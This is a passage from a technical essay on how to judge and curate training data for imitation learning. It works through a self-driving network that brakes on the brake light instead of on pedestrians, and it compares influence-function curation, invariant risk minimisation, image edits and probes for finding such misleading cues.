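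The observation about coverage doesn't depend on the derivation. Suppose an expert's path through a building has ten states, and two logs each record that path plus ten extra steps. The first log's extra steps are a wrong action in each state on the path, while the second's are all in a room that the path never enters. Both logs contain 20 distinct state–action pairs, so their SACo is the same, but an offline learner can estimate how much return it would lose by leaving the path only from the first. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* likewise concludes that coverage and quality together don't establish whether a log has enough data around the states that a good policy uses. Kumar and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since replacing expert successes with failed attempts greatly improved CQL's performance.

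For a clone, the ranking of the two logs reverses, because in one log half the recorded actions in each state along the path are wrong, while the other has only correct actions there. Departures can also help a learner stop relying on the brake light, if the log includes a driver who fails to brake for a pedestrian and a reward that reflects the result. But you can't tell from a count of departures whether any of them separates the pedestrian from the light.

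### One dataset, two uses

All these measures share a difficulty that a better formula can't remove. For example, a dataset might contain recordings of a person sorting parcels onto two conveyor belts, one for fragile parcels and one for sturdy ones. Half the parcels are fragile. A fragile parcel has a red label 90% of the time and comes from the left shelf 90% of the time. A sturdy parcel has a blue label 90% of the time and comes from the right shelf 90% of the time. Among parcels of each kind, the label and the shelf are independent. A robot can observe only a parcel's label and shelf.

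Two warehouses train the same robot on these recordings. In warehouse A, the labels mean the same as before, but somebody has swapped the shelves. In warehouse B, the shelves are unchanged, but the supplier has switched the colours. The table shows the percentage of parcels that each rule sorts correctly.

| Rule | In the recordings | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the label | 90 | 90 | 10 |
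| Follow the shelf | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Follow both, and choose at random if they disagree | 90 | 50 | 50 |

The label is helpful in warehouse A and misleading in warehouse B, and the shelf is the reverse. Any measure computed from the recordings gives the same result for both warehouses, because the recordings are the same. A measure that marks the label as helpful and the shelf as misleading is therefore right about A and wrong about B. More recordings wouldn't help, and neither would knowing the exact probabilities behind them or which learner will use them. Knowing what caused what in the recordings isn't enough either, since the same brake light helps the passenger and misleads the network that controls the brake.

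Real uses may be less contrary than this. If warehouse managers move shelves often and suppliers rarely change their colours, trusting the label is sensible. A dataset might even include a note that the shelves moved every month, but using that note requires assuming that the future will vary as the past did. Similarly, if high epiplexity usually goes with good transfer, that is a finding about the tasks people tend to care about, and a user with an unusual task can't rely on it.

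Influence measures, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model's predictions, also need some cases on which to judge those predictions. In the warehouse example, a few correctly sorted parcels from where the robot will work would show which cue to trust. Without such information, and with the two warehouses equally likely, each of the three rules sorts half the parcels correctly on average, which is no better than chance.

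## Testing structure with a model, a second environment or an intervention

Evidence about which regularities will hold once the learner is in use has to come from outside the training set. People can get it by running the trained policy, comparing recordings from several places, changing a suspected feature, or asking the demonstrator what mattered. These methods take different amounts of effort, and several would miss the problem with the brake light.

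### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

The direct way to learn whether a demonstration helps is to train without it and test the result, but a thousand demonstrations would require a thousand training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single run. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing simulated demonstrations for real robots, gives the standard definition. Let $\theta$ be the trained model's parameters, $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on a training example $z$, and $f(\theta)$ any measure of performance. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in training. The average loss had a gradient of zero at $\theta$, and the extra weight adds $\epsilon\nabla\ell(z)$, so the parameters shift until the gradient is zero again. If the matrix $H$ holds the curvature of the average loss, they shift by $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$ per unit of weight, and $f$ changes at the rate

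$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z).$$

Removing one of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so it changes $f$ by about $-\Psi(z)/n$.

Suppose a robot learns a single number, how far to reach, from four demonstrations of 1, 1, 1 and 5 centimetres. With a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, it learns the average, 2. If the right reach in use is 1, the error in use is $f=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, so $\nabla f=1$. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the last demonstration is −3, so $\Psi=3$, which means the demonstration is harmful. Removing it should lower the error by 0.75, but the actual reduction is 0.5. The estimate has the right sign but the wrong size because dropping one demonstration in four is not a small change. If the right reach in use is 5, the same demonstration is valuable, since the calculation gives $\Psi=-9$ and removing it should raise the error by 2.25.

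The estimate is also specific to one learner, because the gradients and curvature are computed from that learner's parameters at the end of one training run.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply this to robots, with the policy's expected return as the measure of performance. Nobody can differentiate the return directly, since it depends on how the world responds. They therefore use an identity from reinforcement learning, which replaces the gradient of the return with an average over test runs:

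$$\Psi_\pi(\xi)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a demonstration, $\tau$ is a test run of $T$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the demonstrated step $(s,a)$ raised the log-probability of choosing action $a'$ in state $s'$. A demonstration gets a low score if it raised the probability of the actions that the robot took in failed runs. One can then remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores or pick those with the highest scores from a new batch.

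One of their experiments closely resembles the brake-light problem. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each motion occurred more often with one background colour. The researchers tested the robot with the white background that usually went with the horizontal pull. The original policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, often pulling horizontally even though a book lay on top. After the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations, the success rate rose to 84%. A method that selects demonstrations by mutual information barely helped because it favoured the horizontal pulls, which varied less.

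In another task, the robot could slide a recycling bin into place or pick it up and move it. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding, and the policy always slid the bin. Agia and colleagues then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the policy failed every time. After curation, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

The extra information here is a set of scored test runs. On two simulated tasks, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs, and a harder task needed 50 to 100. Calculating the ranking from these runs takes about as much compute as training the policy. Curation doesn't always help. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

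The curated datasets also improved $\pi_0$, a much larger policy that wasn't used in the scoring. This qualifies the point that scores are specific to one learner. Agia and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that clumsy demonstrations and unreliable strategies are likely to hurt any policy. That explanation wouldn't apply to a cue that affects one network but not another.

In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the calculation practical for a policy with billions of parameters. They compressed the gradients and approximated the curvature, which cut the computation for 50 simulated tasks from 8,054.6 GPU hours to 25.7. On six tasks with real robots, a policy trained on the best two thirds of the demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of 150 trials, compared with 60.0% for all the data and 50.0% for a random two thirds. Chance could explain the gap between 68.0% and 60.0%, but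 it is less likely to explain the gap between 68.0% and 50.0%, where both policies were trained on the same amount of data.

### Scoring by held-out loss

Test runs on real robots are slow, so some methods do without them. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) uses a datamodel, which predicts a policy's performance from the list of examples in its training set. Its datamodel gives each example a score and adds up the scores. One way to find the scores is to train many policies on random subsets of the data and regress their performance on which examples each subset contained. For large policies, *DataMIL* instead finds the scores by differentiating through the training process.

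The method measures performance by the loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. In one simulated task, this led to only slightly less success than scoring by test runs, and training on the selected tenth of the data led to seven times as many successes as training on the full dataset. The method also found useful recordings in Open X-Embodiment for a robot that doesn't appear in that dataset. It takes several times as much computation as training on all the data. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) likewise defines a demonstration's quality by how much it lowers the loss on validation demonstrations.

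This substitute works if the held-out demonstrations resemble the conditions of use in the ways that matter. In the brake-light car they don't, because the light works in the held-out recordings too. A training example that strengthens the network's reliance on the light therefore lowers the held-out loss and gets a good score.

The scores can also change from one training run to the next. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated three methods that train a model, including the two above, with different random seeds. Each method picked 45 demonstrations per task, and any two of its selections had only about 26 to 32 in common. On a benchmark of ten tasks, two of the three methods led to no more successes than random selection. The researchers had developed a rival method and had to adapt the other methods' code, and their comparison doesn't include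 CUPID.

The rival method, PICKER, runs an existing policy on every candidate demonstration, without training a model, and favours those where the policy's errors point the same way as its errors on the target task. For a task of putting a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy, a method based on visual similarity picked 23 demonstrations from the same scene that put the book in the front compartment. PICKER picked four of those, along with 22 from another scene that put the book in the back compartment. Its selections were about 90% the same across seeds, and it took 2.1 minutes per task, compared with 13 to 505 minutes for the methods that train a model. But PICKER also depends on a few target demonstrations, and it would not filter out a misleading feature present in all of them.

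### Features that stay stable across environments

Another approach uses recordings from several environments and a label that records where each one came from. If a feature's relation to the output changes from place to place, it will probably change again. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features for which the same predictor is the best one in every environment. Searching for these directly is hard, so practitioners use a penalty. In the form that Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, give, the learner minimises

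$$\sum_{e}\Big[L^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}L^e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $L^e$ is the average error in environment $e$ and $\Phi$ is the predictor. The number $w$ rescales all the predictions. If a small change in $w$ would lower the error in some environment, the predictor isn't the best one there, and the penalty is positive.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the gauge example, $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Ordinary training on the pool gives the gauge a weight of 0.94. The gradient with respect to $w$ is then 0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first and slightly too small in the second. These errors cancel in the pool, but the penalty squares each gradient before adding them, so it comes to 0.69. The penalty is zero in both environments only for the causal predictor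 and for a predictor that always outputs zero.

However, the pooled predictor has errors of 0.92 and 0.96, while the causal predictor has errors of 10 and 20. The causal predictor therefore scores better on the penalised objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 41. The recordings give no basis for setting $\lambda$ that high, since choosing $\lambda$ to minimise error on held-out data from the same environments would set it to zero.

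Risk extrapolation, from Krueger and colleagues, penalises differences between the errors in different environments. In this example, it would wrongly favour the gauge, whose errors are nearly equal (0.92 and 0.96), over the causal predictor, whose errors are 10 and 20. If the environments differed only in how accurate the gauge is, the causal predictor's error would be the same everywhere and any predictor that used the gauge would have unequal errors, so the method would give the right answer. Which test works depends on what varies between the environments.

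*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved for a linear setting that the method can fail unless there are more environments than misleading features. Suppose that, during braking, two gauges read 3 and 1 above normal in one city and 1 and 3 above normal in another, with the same amount of noise. Neither gauge is stable, but their sum is 4 in both cities, so a learner can keep both gauges and pass the test. A third city where both read 1 would show that the sum, now 2, is not stable either. A camera image could contain hundreds of misleading features, and few datasets come from hundreds of suitably different places. For non-linear models, the paper also showed that the method can fail badly when the test data don't resemble the training data, which is the situation it is meant for.

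Practical tests were also discouraging. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for generalising to new environments on seven image datasets and found that, with careful tuning, ordinary empirical risk minimisation did as well as the methods designed for the purpose. They also argued that such a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings like $\lambda$.

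Imitation is harder because a policy's actions affect its later observations. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, assume that each observation combines a state, which works the same way in every environment, with noise specific to the environment, and that the expert responds only to the state. Their method learns separate representations of the state and the noise, and minimises the information they share. Training also discourages actions that would lead away from the situations the expert visited. They report that the resulting policies generalised to unseen environments in control and healthcare tasks, but that adding the penalty above to existing imitation methods was generally not enough.

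The method relies on two conditions besides the labels. The training environments must differ in the misleading features but not in the causes of the expert's actions, and the learner must observe everything the expert responds to. The second condition fails if, for example, a driver reacts to sirens that the recordings omit.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann added the penalty to adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's and the policy learns to make the two harder to tell apart. On four simulated robots, the penalty raised the average reward of one such method, for example from 2,163 to 4,291 for the four-legged Ant, though results varied widely between runs. In a simple navigation task, the penalty improved the score in only 16 of the 32 comparisons in their table, which doesn't support the consistent benefit they describe.

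None of these tests would reject the brake light in an ordinary fleet. The light comes on with the brake in every car and every city, so its relation to braking is as stable as any in the data. The link between pedestrians and braking may well vary more, because drivers in some cities are less patient. The tests could reject the light only if some cars had dead bulbs or different wiring.

### Changing the suspected feature

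Someone who already suspects that the network relies on the light can test this by painting the light on or off in an image and leaving everything else unchanged. The causality score for video games also changed the input, but it replaced whole frames, so it could not show which part of the screen mattered. Wiring the real bulb to a switch and turning it on and off shows whether the driver relies on it. If the network's braking changes with the light and the driver's doesn't, the network is using something that does not cause the driver's actions. De Haan and colleagues' targeted interventions automated part of this process by running policies that used different inputs.

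Even when nobody can intervene, training can make more use of the accidental experiments in a log. Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They built datasets in which most examples fitted a misleading rule, then compared random sampling of training examples with active sampling, which favours the more informative ones. Both reduced causal confusion as training went on, but active sampling was much more efficient.

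The gauge example suggests why active sampling could help. When one car in a hundred has a broken gauge, the learner gives the gauge a weight of 0.78. If training samples those cars often enough that they make up half the examples, the weight falls to 0.25 without any new recordings. This requires extra computation and raises the error in cars with working gauges. Active sampling can't help if the log contains no counterexamples. It may also concentrate on the wrong cases, since a stop for an unrecorded siren looks as surprising as a useful counterexample.

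Dai and colleagues instead get the information from the demonstrator. A person teaching their robot to pick up a cup sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and describes the action aloud, as in "pick up the cup". A program finds the marked and named objects in each image and blacks out the rest. A first network learns from these masked images to copy the person's actions and to locate the markers. A second network learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or speech after training.

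In a user study, ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, using demonstrations with and without markers and speech. Each person had five minutes per method, including the time to place the markers, and gave on average about nine demonstrations with markers and speech and eleven without. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of pooled data, which came to 13 demonstrations with markers and speech and 15 without. The robot succeeded in more than 77% of tests when trained with markers and speech and about 40% when trained without them. It failed to pick up the cup in 15% of tests with them and 48% without.

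Some of this gain may have come from additional pictures rather than from the marking. The method can learn from images of new arrangements in which someone has labelled the important objects but shown no actions, which ordinary cloning cannot use. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a block from the middle of a table after seeing demonstrations only at the sides. After 120 demonstrations, the marking method almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time, but the marking method also had labelled pictures of the block in other places.

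Another simulated task shows why someone has to supply this knowledge. The robot had to open a drawer if a bulb was lit and move a sliding door if it wasn't. Because the bulb was a cause of the demonstrator's action, a general rule to ignore indicator lights would have made the policy fail.

People in the study took less than 15 seconds to attach the markers, but marking assumes that people know what they respond to. If a driver forgot to mention the mirrors, the program would black out a real cause of braking, and the clone would lack information that the expert uses.

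### What a trained model has absorbed

Editing an image tests one suspected feature at a time, while a probe can test more generally whether a model's earlier training has given it the right structure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. They then trained it further on small datasets for new tasks that depend on the same physics, such as predicting the forces on the planets. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have generalized from these few examples in line with Newton's laws. Instead, it behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

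Here the extra information is a theory of the right structure, which the researchers need to create the new tasks. The test needs only modest computation, but few fields have a theory as complete as Newton's.

One could build a similar probe for the driving network by retraining a copy to sound the horn, using a hundred images in which the light is on whenever a pedestrian is present and off whenever the road is clear. Both cues predict the correct response equally well in these images, so one would then test the copy on images with only one of the two cues. Whichever cue sets off the horn is the one that the earlier training made the network more likely to use. This wouldn't prove that the original network brakes by the same cue, so the image-editing test is still necessary.

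### A worked procedure for the brake light

A network trained on 100 hours of recordings from one car that show the dashboard might predict the driver's braking almost perfectly on held-out images.

| Test | What it requires | Would it flag the light? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on held-out loss | Held-out recordings from the same car | No, because using the light lowers the loss |
| Influence on success | 25 to 100 scored test drives | Not by name, though the drives would reveal the failure |
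| Comparing cities where every light works | A label for each recording's city | No, because the light behaves the same everywhere |
| Comparing cars with working and dead bulbs | Cars with dead bulbs and a label for each car | Probably, if enough bulbs are dead |
| Editing the light in images | Someone who suspects the light | Yes |
| Asking the driver what mattered | A little of the driver's time | Yes, because the driver would leave it out |
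| The horn probe | A small set of new labels | It would show a preference for the light |

Scoring demonstrations by their influence on success would give low scores to the wrong recordings. In a failed test drive, the network does not brake for a pedestrian while the light is off. The recordings that encouraged this are ordinary stretches of driving with the light off and nobody braking, so they would get the low scores. Deleting them wouldn't help, because the light would still coincide with braking in nearly all the remaining recordings. Filtering worked for the bookshelf because the demonstrations included both motions with both backgrounds.

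It makes sense to test the network's behaviour first. On a closed track, the network can drive towards a dummy pedestrian 50 times, with a person ready to take over. If it fails to brake 40 times, while a second network trained with the dashboard masked fails four times, something on the dashboard is harming the first network's performance. The next test can identify the cause by using 1,000 held-out images in which the driver is braking for a pedestrian, and editing one dashboard item at a time. If the network brakes in 98% of the original images, 97% with the clock painted out and 25% with the light edited to look unlit, it relies on the light. The clock serves as a control, since any edit might disturb the network.

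At this point, masking the light and retraining takes less work than collecting more data. But the test drives need repeating afterwards, because the speedometer needle also drops when the driver brakes, and the network may learn to rely on the needle instead.

More data is worth considering if masking is impractical or the network keeps finding substitutes. To choose what kind of data to collect, researchers can train on 10, 30 and 100 hours and repeat the editing test each time. They can also compare the held-out errors of networks trained with and without the dashboard.

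| Result | Likely explanation | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Braking with the light painted off rises from 25% to 50% to 75%, and masking the dashboard doesn't raise the held-out error | The network is still learning the real causes | More hours from the same source |
| Braking stays near 25%, and masking raises the held-out error even with 100 hours | The light provides information that the camera misses | Other inputs, such as sound or the mirrors |
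| Braking stays near 25%, and masking doesn't raise the error | Too few images separate the light from the pedestrian | Drives with the bulb disconnected, or the network's own drives with the driver's labels |
| The masked network brakes on familiar streets but not elsewhere | The recordings cover too few places | Recordings from other towns |

In the third case, the counterexamples already in the recordings are worth trying first. If each stop lasts 50 images, the light is off only in the first one, and drawing that image 49 times as often would mean that the light is off in half the braking examples. But the image a tenth of a second earlier looks almost the same, and the driver hasn't braked yet, so the network is trained to give opposite answers for nearly identical pictures. With the bulb disconnected, every stop supplies 50 images of braking with the light off, including ones in which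 the pedestrian is close.
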